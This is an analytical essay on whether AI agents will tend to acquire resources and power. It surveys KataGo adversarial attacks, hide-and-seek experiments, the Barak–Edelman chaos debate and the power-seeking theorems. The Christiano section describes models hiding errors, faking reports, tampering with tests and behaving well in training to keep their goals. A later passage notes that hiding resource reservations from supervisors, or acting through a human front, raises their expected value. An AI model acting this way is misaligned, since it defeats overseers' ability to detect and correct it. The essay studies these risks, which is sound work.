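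The adversary plays Go badly, and human amateurs can beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. An expert player on the research team learned the strategy from game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to win.

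More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million search steps per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Search couldn't reliably make up for the network's errors in evaluating these positions.

KataGo's defences worked well against attacks it had already faced but poorly against new ones. Its developers added positions with rings of stones to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against the improved program. They also tried two defences of their own: nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a network with a different architecture.

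| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained adversary | KataGo-style program's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 4,096 |
| Extra training on rings of stones | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Different network architecture | 78% | 65,536 |

Most of the reliable new attacks still used rings, in variations that people find no harder to handle. The defences made attacks require more compute, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. They suspect that self-play partly causes the weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself gains little from exploring unusual positions.

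During at least part of KataGo's self-play training, either copy could have beaten the other by attacking a ring of stones, but neither copy learned to do this. Competition between similar systems can leave a very effective strategy unused for a long time, even when each system plans.

However, these failures may matter little in ordinary play. If such positions arose in one normal game in 1,000 and always made KataGo lose, it would lose only 0.1% of its games because of them. KataGo could then be close to optimal against ordinary opponents but far from optimal against one looking for its weakness. Whether a similar gap would stop an AI system from acquiring resources depends on whether opportunities to do so are common in its work or arise only in situations it never learned to judge.

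### How acquisition strategies can go unused

An agent may never try an acquisition strategy during training, just as the agent in the building task almost never completed all ten steps by chance. Training would then never reinforce that strategy. An agent can also learn by imitation the strategies that people have described, but people write less often about strategies that depend on something only an AI can do, such as running thousands of copies of itself.

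Long-range planning may also lower an agent's score before it raises it. Suppose an agent learns by making small changes to its behaviour and keeping the improvements. In the 100-step task, one building step lowers its score from 100 to 99, and nine lower it to 91. Only the tenth raises it to 180, and the agent may have stopped adding building steps before then.

Even an agent that plans might not think of the best strategy. An agent that has to speed up a slow program may compare three ways of rewriting the code without considering whether to rent a faster computer. It compares the rewrites correctly but misses the best option. Satisficing makes this more likely, because the agent stops looking as soon as it finds a rewrite that is fast enough.

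Finally, learned norms can rule out a strategy. An accountant who manages a client's money doesn't consider each day whether to steal it. If someone explained how to do it without getting caught, the accountant could understand the explanation and still refuse. A model might similarly learn to stay within its permissions even when it understands that exceeding them would help with its task.

An agent may leave an option unused because it overlooked the option or because it objects to it. Better search or wider experience can reveal an overlooked option, but understanding an option won't necessarily make an agent drop its objection. Pointing the option out can help distinguish the two cases. If the agent then uses it, the agent had probably missed it, but if it declines even when the option is clearly useful, a norm or a goal is the more likely explanation.

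### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, let agents discover tools by competing. Two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a point for each step when the seekers could see none of them and lost a point otherwise, while the seekers received the opposite reward. Agents could grab objects or lock them in place but received no reward for doing so. Each game lasted 240 steps, and during the first 96 the seekers couldn't move and no agent received any reward.

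At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by moving boxes together and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps. Only 10 million games later, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before the seekers could move. The researchers expected this to be the last new strategy, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride the box to the shelter, exploiting a quirk of the simulation. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building.

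These results can support either side. The boxes and ramps were available from the beginning, and controlling them would have helped, but the agents left them unused for tens of millions of games. Someone who tested the agents after 20 million games might reasonably have concluded that they didn't use tools. Discovery also depended on the training conditions. Training never converged when Baker and colleagues cut the amount of experience behind each update to a quarter, and fewer strategies appeared when they varied the environment less.

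That conclusion would soon have been wrong. The researchers' standard setup played 132 million games in 34 hours, and at that rate the hiders began building shelters after about six hours. They learned to do this even though building earned no reward at the time. Each team's successes also gave the other a reason to find a new strategy; the seekers, for example, had little use for ramps until the hiders had shelters.

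The agents did all this without explicit search. During a game, a network chose each action directly from what the agent could see and remember. There is also some evidence that the agents had learned rules that worked in this game rather than a general understanding of building. When the researchers retrained them to build a shelter around a cylinder with the same kinds of boxes, they learned this slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, and ended up no better. They did have an advantage on three of the five tests, including one that required placing boxes on marked sites.

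### Models with many motivations

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that real AI models differ from the agents in the theory. He criticises the claim that training on many tasks where power is useful will teach a model to seek power in general. He thinks people who make this claim are treating a rough argument about incentives as proof, and that people have repeatedly failed to predict how models generalise from millions of training environments.

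Amodei thinks the argument wrongly assumes that a model must pursue one narrow goal "in a clean, consequentialist manner". He says Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex. Models inherit many humanlike motivations and characters, which he calls personas, from the human writing they learn to imitate. Later training is believed to select among these personas more than it gives the model a new goal. This training can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

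If this is right, a model could write excellent code as a conscientious engineer would, without comparing every possible way to finish the program. It might understand that controlling more computers would improve its chances and still have no motivation to seek that control. But Amodei is describing models trained with current methods. If developers rely more heavily on rewards for long-term results, as Byrnes expects they would have to for AI that could invent new sciences, those rewards could outweigh the inherited character.

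Amodei rejects the argument from first principles that dangerous behaviour is inevitable, or even probable, but he still regards it as a real risk. He says that models become more coherent over long periods as they grow more capable, because longer tasks require it. A model might also seek power because it has adopted a power-hungry character from fiction, without calculating that power would help it.

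Critics of this position point out that resources are useful whatever the psychology of a particular model. Even if one company builds a capable system that doesn't seek resources, another could build a more powerful one that does. Defenders can accept this and still deny that every capable system will seek resources. The disagreement is then partly about whether developers and customers would choose the resource-seeking system, and whether they could detect what it was doing.

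### How heuristic systems might still acquire resources

Following a heuristic can lead a system to acquire resources. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the hiders locked the ramps before the seekers could reach them, and so kept control of a resource they would otherwise have lost. A language model could learn the rule "get access first" from human advice or from training on many tasks where access helped. A system that followed this rule automatically might acquire more than a planner would. It would ask for an administrator's password before a task that didn't need one, just as the agent with the rule "if there is no tool, build one" built the tool even when the task was too short for the tool to be useful.

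A system that normally relies on heuristics can also search when it needs to. Leela's network plays well alone and much better as part of a search program. A language-model agent might likewise habitually list several plans before a long job and estimate the result of each, or it could write a program to find the best schedule. We can therefore infer little about what a system could do with more time and better tools from evidence that it usually acts without planning.

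Many agents may also find a strategy that a single agent would miss. Suppose a developer runs a million copies of an agent, each doing 100 tasks a day, and one task in 10 million leads by chance to a profitable new strategy. The copies would find it about ten times a day. If the developer then trained the next version on the most successful attempts, a strategy that had been too rare to notice could become common. At the same rate of 100 million tasks a day, copies of the agent that completes the tool by chance once in 14 billion attempts would do so about every 140 days.

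More exploration could also weaken norms. If an agent occasionally exceeds its permissions and scores higher as a result, training on the score alone will make it more likely to do so again. Developers can prevent this by penalising those attempts, but only if their monitoring catches them.

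## The view that long-range planning pays little in an unpredictable world

Even a system that can plan years ahead may gain little from it if nobody can foresee the results well enough to choose between plans. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), argue that this unpredictability limits AI much as it limits people. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science. They accept, for the sake of argument, that some AI systems will be able to carry out strategies over several years, but they think such systems would have no great advantage over people who use AI for shorter tasks.

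### Work that people can grade

Barak and Edelman define a short-term goal as producing something that people can judge on its own merits, such as a program, a scientific paper or a bridge design. A long-term goal, such as maximising a company's value over the next decade, calls for a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until somebody has carried it out. Designing a bridge counts as short-term even if the bridge will stand for a century, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. An AI with short-term goals can also act without supervision, for example by driving a car or trading shares, so the category includes much more than the tools Karnofsky had in mind.

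A powerful AI with long-term goals could take control of the world from people, they argue, only if such systems were so much more useful than other AI that people who used only short-term systems couldn't compete. They imagine two companies. In one, a human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers. An adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss, and explain that this would increase market share. In the other, an AI is the chief executive, and it may follow a strategy that it can justify only with an enormous tree of moves and countermoves, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen. The owners would have to trust it blindly, and would benefit only if they kept trusting it.

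Branwen's argument that people slow AI down is weaker here, because a company that reviews its strategy four times a year loses little if each review takes a day.

### How quickly forecasts fail

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting conditions soon lead to large differences in the outcome. Suppose a forecast starts with an error of 1%, the error doubles every month, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 100%. It then lasts log<sub>2</sub>(100) = 6.6 months. Data a hundred times better would cut the starting error to 0.01%, but the forecast would last only 13.3 months. Each further hundredfold improvement adds 6.6 months. A five-year forecast would need a starting error about 10<sup>16</sup> times smaller than 1%.

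More computing power can't overcome this, because the doubling time depends on the system, not the forecaster. Barak and Edelman conclude that sophisticated forecasts beat simple ones by a wide margin at first, but that the margin shrinks until both do equally badly. They claim that small causes can have large effects in companies and countries too, but not that these meet the formal definition of chaos.

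The conclusion depends heavily on the doubling time. If errors double every five years instead of every month, a forecast with an initial error of 1% lasts 33 years. Some important quantities change this slowly. Everyone who will be 30 in 2050 has already been born, so a planner can estimate their number fairly well now. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, similarly argued in reply to the essay that fast and slow processes run side by side, and that a planner can start with the slow ones and fill in the details later.

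### Weather, forecasters and chief executives

Weather forecasting is the clearest example of the pattern. Barak and Edelman cite historical data showing that forecasts have improved a great deal, although accuracy still falls sharply with each extra day ahead. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), nobody can predict specific weather more than about ten days ahead, and beyond that, averages of past weather predict better than a detailed model of the atmosphere.

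They expect economic forecasting to work similarly. *Keynesian chaos revisited* (2024) analyses a simple model of an economy that can behave chaotically, and finds numerically that one can still predict future GDP levels on average. A company in such an economy could estimate how much capacity it would need in a typical year, even though it couldn't time its investments to the next boom.

Barak and Edelman also cite advice from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies unusually accurate forecasters. He advises forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb answers nearly as well as careful analysis, and questions where even elaborate statistics do no better than chance. Effort helps most on the questions in between. This supports the idea that extra intelligence sometimes stops helping, but questions about the distant future aren't always harder than questions about the near future.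 An eclipse decades away is easier to predict than tomorrow's lottery numbers.

Their remaining evidence is about people. Dal Bó and colleagues compared Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests across occupations.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above the average man |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
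| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

The heads of the largest companies earned about three times as much as doctors but had lower cognitive test scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population.

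But we would expect lower scores even if cognitive ability mattered a great deal, because companies also select leaders for other traits. Suppose leadership ability is the sum of ten independent and equally important traits, one of which is cognitive ability. People who are three standard deviations above average overall, roughly the top 0.1%, will then average only 0.95 standard deviations above the mean on each trait. That is close to the figure for the heads of large companies. Yet in this model, an extra standard deviation of cognitive ability helps a leader as much as an extra standard deviation of any other trait. Someone average in the other nine traits could do equally well if their cognitive ability were 9.5 standard deviations above the mean. No human is that far above the mean, but an AI system might be, if the scale is still meaningful at that level.

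The table also shows that chief executives' scores rise with company size. This fits their argument poorly, because larger companies presumably involve longer plans and more people. Edelman later agreed that the comparison might be the weakest point in the essay. He added that even if cleverer chief executives would do better, human ones might get the same benefit from short-term AI.

AI Impacts accepts part of the argument. It thinks that chaos in a system reduces the gain from additional intelligence, but not the skill needed to do as well as possible, since finding good heuristics is itself difficult. It expects the gap between a very intelligent AI and people with limited AI assistance to be smaller than one might think, though not close to zero.

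The essay *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the same reasoning would imply that humans can't plan either. People evidently can, because they have learned to use regularities in the world. So the argument works only if people have already found most of those regularities. The fact that weather forecasts become less accurate further ahead can't show this for business or politics, where nobody knows how good the best possible forecast would be.

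### Why strategy is hard to test

An experiment could in principle settle the matter for companies by giving some an AI chief executive and others a human one with AI advisers, but it would have to be large. If the better arrangement adds two percentage points to a company's annual growth, and growth varies between companies with a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need about 800 companies in each group for a year for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. Testing a strategy that sacrifices growth at first would require a longer trial.

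Long-range forecasting is similarly hard to test, because a ten-year forecast made in 2026 can't be scored until 2036. Researchers can ask a model about past events instead, but the model may have read what happened. They can avoid this by training a model only on text written before those events, provided that no later text has leaked into the data. To test Barak and Edelman's claim, they would then have to compare the model with a simple rule and with human forecasters over several time spans. If the model beat people by as much on five-year forecasts as on one-month forecasts, that would count against the claim.

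One of the essay's supporting arguments is now dated. In 2022, Barak and Edelman could say that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since used it widely to train language-model agents, though most heavily on tasks with checkable results, where the essay expected AI to do best.

### Wealth and technology keep growing

Kosoy mainly objects that the argument misapplies chaos theory. Chaos erases information about the starting point in systems that stay within a fixed range. The temperature in Stockholm next July will be somewhere in the usual range for July whatever anyone does now, so the best available forecast is the historical average. Wealth and technology are not confined to such a range, at least until they approach physical limits that are still far away, so an agent that gains an early lead in them may keep it.

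In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) says it is reasonable to expect world economic growth to converge to 2.5% a year or less this century, then tests that view against estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE or earlier. Slower growth wouldn't remove Kosoy's objection, because an economy that grows by 2.5% a year is still nearly 12 times as large after a century.

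Long-run growth can make some choices easier to judge over a longer horizon. Suppose two investments have continuously compounded growth rates that average 5% and 2% a year, and each rate varies independently with a standard deviation of ten percentage points a year.

| Years | Typical error in forecasting the logarithm of either investment | Chance that the faster-growing investment is ahead |
|---|---|---|
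| 1 | 0.1 | 58% |
| 25 | 0.5 | 86% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 98% |

The choice between the investments becomes clearer with time even though the forecasts get worse, because the average gap grows in proportion to the number of years, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. But the planner needs to know the two growth rates. An observer who judged the investments only by watching them would still pick the wrong one 14% of the time after 25 years.

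Barak replied that one can separate the world into a predictable part and a chaotic part. Wealth may keep growing, but a fairly simple rule captures whatever is predictable about it, and the rest is noise. He added that complex rules tend to be more sensitive to noise than simple ones. Kosoy doubted the argument would hold up unless Barak made it more rigorous. Barak's argument fits the example above, where "choose the investment with the higher average growth" is as good as any elaborate plan.

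If Barak is right, AI may have little advantage over people in long-range strategy. But an AI following a simple rule can still acquire resources. In the essay's example, an adviser proposes giving up profit now for market share. This is an acquisition strategy, and a person can understand it and measure its progress. Barak similarly said in the discussion that a business may sacrifice profit for growth as long as it makes measurable progress on something. The essay is therefore a reason to doubt that AI systems will win by brilliant long-range schemes, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they will accumulate generally useful things.

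### Long projects without long forecasts

An agent can also pursue a distant goal by making short forecasts and correcting its course. If its error doubles every month, but it measures the situation monthly to within 1%, its error never exceeds 2%, however long the project lasts. AI Impacts gives the example of influencing the weather by seeding clouds, which would require new adjustments every day. It also notes that a good pinball player can't plan beyond a few bounces, but can aim the ball away from the parts of the table where its motion is most chaotic. Similarly, a company can make its future easier to predict by acquiring resources, such as when it buys its main supplier or keeps enough stock to last through a strike.

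Barak expects AI to work through long tasks in this way. He thinks a self-driving car will cross the United States by dividing the journey into short drives, and that its developers won't train it by rewarding it only when it reaches Los Angeles. As in Drexler's proposal for AI services, people could inspect each part. *How Planning Helps* argues that a long-range plan is useful even for this kind of trial and error, because it sets out what to vary and what counts as success. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested in his reply to the essay that most planning is itself a short task. Someone can write a ten-year plan in an afternoon, by ordinary reasoning, though it may take ten years to find out whether it was good.

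Other critics replied that a highly capable AI would know which strategies gave it an advantage, and that if elaborate schemes didn't work, it would use simple ones, such as breaking into as many computers as possible. Barak answered that defenders would have AI too and could use it to find and fix the same weaknesses, so attackers wouldn't necessarily have the advantage. Kosoy thought Barak underestimated how hard it is to tell a short-term system exactly what to defend. Christiano was more hopeful about computer security than about other kinds of defence, but he pointed out that people who rely on AI to restrain other AI are safe only if their own systems don't turn against them.

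Barak and Edelman are also sceptical that superior intelligence would let AI manipulate people, since an adult can't easily talk a child out of a toy. AI Impacts adds that parts of the brain may behave chaotically within a second, which would rule out planning a conversation by simulating the listener. But influence doesn't always require predicting what individuals will do. If 3% of people say yes to a request, an agent that asks 10,000 people can expect about 300 to agree, give or take 17, without knowing which ones.

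### Long-term goals that nobody ordered

Christiano agreed that AI's advantage would probably lie in short, well-defined tasks. His main objection was that AI systems might acquire long-term goals even if nobody wanted long-term plans from them.

This could happen, for example, with an AI that writes software. Its developers judge each program by its first hour in use, because running a program reveals more than reading it. Training then favours good programs, but it also favours programs that hide errors or fake user reports for an hour. If the developers discover the deception a week later and train the model against it, the model may learn to be honest, or it may learn to avoid anything they would notice within a week. In the second case, the developers have unintentionally lengthened its training horizon from an hour to a week. If they keep doing this, they may end up with a model whose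 choices depend on whether anyone will ever be able to correct it.

Selection between models could have the same effect. Suppose 950 of 1,000 candidate models have short-term goals and tamper with their tests whenever they can, while 50 have long-term goals and behave well to avoid discovery. If the developers catch and discard 90% of the models that tamper, 95 short-term models remain, and the share with long-term goals rises from 5% to 34%. A second round raises it to 84%.

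Edelman objected that this requires companies to ignore a problem that hurts them. He likened using a deceptive AI to employing a dishonest accountant, which businesses pay to avoid. He also doubted that AI systems would hide their tampering so well that nobody became alarmed. Christiano replied that companies would notice the annoyance, but that the quickest fix would often be to train away the visible symptoms. His "wild guess" was that there was about a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

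Christiano's other route is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training to keep training from changing its long-term goal. Almost any long-term goal would give a sufficiently aware system this reason to score well, but few short-term goals would. He gave about a 25% chance that this would become serious soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes.

Edelman found this speculative but plausible. He thought a model with the intended short-term goal might still score better, since training can improve its methods directly over many episodes. A deceptive model has to work out each time why it should cooperate. He also argued that deception would have to arise extremely consistently to support the claim that only AI with long-term goals will be powerful. If it arose only sometimes, people could use the systems that weren't deceptive. Christiano agreed that occasional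 deception would be much better than consistent deception, but warned that people might not be able to tell which systems were deceptive.

Christiano notes that neither route requires a system to be good at long-range planning. His argument, like Byrnes's, could therefore support the prediction that AI systems will want resources without showing that they will become near-optimal planners.

### What uncertainty does to the value of resources

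An agent may want money, computing power or access precisely because it can't predict what it will need. Economists study this with real-options theory, which applies the mathematics of financial options to practical decisions. An option is the right, but not the obligation, to do something later. Its owner benefits from good surprises and can leave the option unused after bad ones, so greater uncertainty can make it more valuable.

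Suppose an agent can reserve some servers for next month. Using them will cost 100 units, and the job they would do is equally likely to be worth more or less than that. The agent learns which before deciding whether to use them. Keeping the reservation costs 8 units. In the last column, there is also a 10% chance that other people react to the reservation in a way that costs the agent 200 units.

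| Possible values of the job | Value of the option | After the holding cost | After others' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 or 110 | 5 | −3 | −23 |
| 60 or 140 | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| 20 or 180 | 40 | 32 | 12 |

The job is worth 100 on average in every row, so an agent that had to commit in advance would gain nothing. The option is worth more in the lower rows only because the possible values are further apart. The agent needs only a rough idea of how widely the values vary, not a forecast of which one will occur.

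The result depends on the agent being able to change its decision. If using the servers cost only 50 units, the agent would use them in the first two rows of the table, and the option would be worth 50 in each, so the extra uncertainty would add nothing. If the agent learned the job's value only after it had to decide, the reservation would be worthless in all three rows.

Uncertainty can also be a reason to wait. Suppose a factory costs 100 units to build, can't be resold, and will be worth either 60 or 160 with equal probability. Building it now gains 10 units on average. An agent that waits to find out, and builds only if the factory will be worth 160, gains 30 on average, minus any cost of the delay. Unpredictability therefore favours flexible resources such as cash over specialised ones such as factories.

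Unlike uncertainty about future needs, which gives an agent a reason to gather general resources, uncertainty about whether it will keep running gives it a reason to work on the task directly. A constant chance at each step that somebody will cancel the task has exactly the same effect as a discount factor. Once that chance exceeds about 6.7% per step, the tool in the earlier example is no longer worth building.

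For an AI agent, the reactions in the table's last column include those of the people who supervise it. Someone who finds that an agent has reserved servers it didn't need may cancel its work or take away its access. Barak thinks people would distrust an AI in a position of power unless it was vastly better than a human, which would make visible accumulation risky. Kosoy replied that an AI could act through a human front and would find plenty of volunteers. If an agent could hide its reservation well enough to cut the chance of a reaction from 10% to 1%, the expected loss would fall from 20 units to 2, and the reservation in the middle row would again be worth making.

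## Does the prediction need near-optimal agents at all?

Whether AI systems approach optimality matters less if agents that fall far short of it also tend to acquire resources. Turner and colleagues proved their theorem for optimal policies, which they used as a formal stand-in for "highly intelligent agents", and left learned policies to later work. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) then showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the tendency doesn't require optimality. It is enough for a decision procedure to be retargetable, meaning that changing its goal input readily changes which outcome it brings about.

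### An example with four outcomes

Suppose an agent can bring about any one of four outcomes. It can write a report with the computer it already has, or it can acquire a bank of servers and use them to design a drug, forecast the weather or render a film. The agent's goal assigns a value to each outcome. We know nothing about the goal, so each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value.

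| How the agent chooses | Chance that it acquires the servers |
|---|---|
| Picks the outcome with the highest value | 75% |
| Picks the outcome with the lowest value | 75% |
| Picks an outcome at random | 75% |
| Picks at random among outcomes above a threshold, or among all four if none is above it | 75% |
| Flips a coin between starting the report and getting the servers | 50% |
| Considers only what it can do without the servers | 0% |

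An agent that chooses among the four outcomes based only on their values will choose each one a quarter of the time, averaged over possible goals. Three of the four need servers, so the agent acquires servers 75% of the time, even if it chooses badly. The agent that flips a coin chooses between two first moves rather than four outcomes, so it acquires servers only half the time.

The result therefore depends on which options the agent considers. Suppose it always notices the report, notices each other outcome with some probability, and picks the best option it has noticed. If that probability is 10%, the agent acquires the servers 14% of the time. This rises to 53% of the time when the probability is 50%, and to 72% when it is 90%. Capability still matters because a more capable agent notices more options.

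Picking an outcome at random also differs from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. If getting the servers takes ten steps, with one right and one wrong action at each, an agent that acts at random will succeed about once in 1,024 attempts. The agent in the table that picks an outcome at random has poor judgement about which outcome to pursue, but it is very good at reaching the one it picks.

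Better judgement can even make an agent less likely to acquire the servers. Suppose the values lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and getting the servers subtracts 0.2 from the value of whatever the agent does with them. An optimal agent then acquires them only 55% of the time, because what it would gain from them is sometimes less than the 0.2 penalty. An agent that picks an outcome at random ignores the penalty and still acquires them 75% of the time.

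### The condition in symbols

Let θ be the goal input, such as a list of values for the outcomes, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in the set A. Let B be another set of outcomes. A permutation φ rearranges the values in θ among the outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B in n ways if, for any list of values, there are n permutations φ<sub>1</sub>, …, φ<sub>n</sub> that meet the following conditions for every rearrangement θ of the list that makes the procedure favour A:

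1. p(A | φ<sub>i</sub>·θ) < p(B | φ<sub>i</sub>·θ), so the rearranged goal makes the procedure favour B.
2. φ<sub>i</sub>·θ is one of the goals under consideration.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same goal, even when they start from different ones.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that at least n times as many rearrangements then favour B as favour A. The proof is by counting, since each goal that favours A has n partners that favour B, and no two goals share a partner.

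In the example, A contains only the report and B contains the other three outcomes. If the values are 10, 5, 2 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign them, six of which give the report the highest value. For each of these six, swapping the report's value with that of the drug, the forecast or the film produces a goal that favours the servers. These three swaps for each of the six account for the other 18.

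Turner and Tadepalli show in their appendix that many procedures meet the condition when B contains n copies of A, in the relabelling sense of the original theorem. These include agents that minimise their utility, agents that pick the best of a few randomly drawn options, and agents that are merely more likely to choose better options. The result extends to procedures that depend only on each option's expected utility.

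The prediction also covers satisficers, though the effect can be weaker. In an example based on Pac-Man, the agent can die immediately or survive to eat a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the agent picks at random among those worth at least 3. If death is worth 0, as it is in two of the six possible orders, the agent always survives. In the other four, death and one fruit both pass the threshold, so the agent is indifferent between them and survives half the time. No order makes it favour death. Satisficing therefore doesn't remove the overall tendency to keep options open, though a particular satisficer may not have it.

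### Outcomes and actions

A procedure that always makes the same move isn't retargetable, because changing its goal makes no difference. A procedure can also be retargetable over actions instead of outcomes, which can reverse the prediction. Turner and Tadepalli use the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has five possible first moves. Suppose four are fatal. An agent that places random values on the moves themselves will choose a fatal one 80% of the time. An agent that values where it ends up will usually make the safe move, because a living player can reach far more outcomes.

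This distinction matters for systems that rely on heuristics, because changing their intended goal may not change what they do. Similarly, a model that imitates people will keep doing what people did. But training can still select heuristics for their results, so the training process may be retargetable over outcomes even if the system it produces never compares outcomes itself.

Turner and Tadepalli therefore also apply the condition to training, treating the reward function as the goal input. They prove that it holds for a simple learner that tries each of the five first moves, estimates their rewards and settles on the best. For longer behaviour in the game, they rely on a less formal argument. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards for collecting items could make it go elsewhere.

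Suppose a better algorithm lets an agent explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If the agent stays in the first room because a key there earns more reward than the sword, swapping the two rewards will make it leave.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive training methods will generally be more retargetable, because developers want methods that can train agents for many different tasks. On this view, growing capability leads to acquisition by widening the range of outcomes that training can reach, whether or not agents become near-optimal. Turner and Tadepalli didn't see how to extend their theorem to infinite worlds that an agent can only partly observe, which would be more realistic.

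### Goals that training leaves open

Developers don't give AI systems goals at random, and training might rule out most goals that favour acquisition. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) examine which goals remain possible after training. They assume an agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one its developers used. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

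In one version of the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fitted both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When the coin was later placed elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then place a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. During training, the agent never visited any of the states it can now reach, so rearranging the values of those states produces goals that fit its training equally well. Shutdown gives a reward only once, but the agent can return to some other states repeatedly. Suppose shutdown is worth 5, a room is worth 1 per visit, and future visits to the room count as three after discounting. The agent prefers shutdown by 5 to 3. If we swap the two values, it prefers the room by 15 to 1. If there are n states like this room, at least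 n out of every n + 1 goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90% when there are nine such states.

A state counts only if its discounted number of visits is more than 1. If the agent can stay in a state forever once it arrives, then for the state to count, it has to arrive within one step when γ = 0.5, within 22 steps when γ = 0.9, and within 459 steps when γ = 0.99. The strength of the prediction still depends on how much weight the agent gives the future.

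The proof also requires that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. It also assumes that the agent pursues its learned goal optimally, an assumption that Turner and Tadepalli relax. Some of these assumptions matter a great deal. If every step carried a penalty, a patient agent would usually choose shutdown to end the penalties. If developers included shutdown in training, its value would no longer be free to vary. A real agent in an unfamiliar situation will also usually recognise much of what it sees.

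### Finding power useful and pursuing it

Thorstad separates three claims that writers often treat as one: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument that AI threatens human survival depends on all three. The third doesn't follow from the second, since an agent that rents servers to design a drug acquires resources without taking anything from anyone.

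Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that AI systems might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. A country can seek power without wiping out its rivals, since it may place at least some value on the welfare of their people.

Thorstad also objects to counting outcomes. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the original theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the four-outcome example, suppose the agent can write its report in any of 97 fonts, and each font counts as a separate outcome. Only three of the 100 outcomes now need servers, so an agent with random values acquires them 3% of the time.

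A sensible agent wouldn't care about the font and would treat the 97 reports as one outcome, which brings the figure back to 75%. But the prediction then depends on which differences the agent cares about, and we can't learn that by counting outcomes. This is a strong objection to taking the 75% literally, but a weaker one to the general idea that resources are useful, since money and computing power help with many things that goals are plausibly about.

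Thorstad also objects that we learn little about the values an agent is likely to have by rearranging the ones it has. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. He would commit a crime under three-quarters of the possible rearrangements of these values. But he could not easily have ended up with the rearranged values, and adding more possible crimes to the list wouldn't make him more likely to commit one. He expects advanced AI to learn values in a similar way. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

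That answer shows that the model could recognise the harm, but is weak evidence about how an agent would behave during a long task with its reward at stake. Krakovna and Kramar's argument also avoids part of the objection, since they rearrange only the values that training left open. They disagree with Thorstad about how much training leaves open. Few of the rearranged goals are realistic if a system applies what it has learned about harm to unfamiliar situations, but more are if its training behaviour fits many goals that would lead to different behaviour in new situations.

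### How strong is the tendency?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow also considers agents with random desires. He finds that they tend to favour choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve their desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that such agents may favour keeping their options open, but argues that disempowering people might not keep them open, because it would leave them fewer agents to interact with.

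In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said that two opposing biases affect whether an agent seeks power. There are more plans that involve power, which makes the agent more likely to choose one of them, but such plans are less predictable, which counts against them. He had no idea which bias would be stronger.

The four-outcome example can show both effects. Suppose again that each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the agent picks the plan with the highest expected value. The agent can either acquire the servers, which makes three plans possible, or write the report.

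| What each plan with servers leads to | What the agent can do without servers | Chance of acquiring them |
|---|---|---|
| One certain outcome | One certain outcome | 75% |
| Either of two outcomes, with equal probability | One certain outcome | 67.5% |
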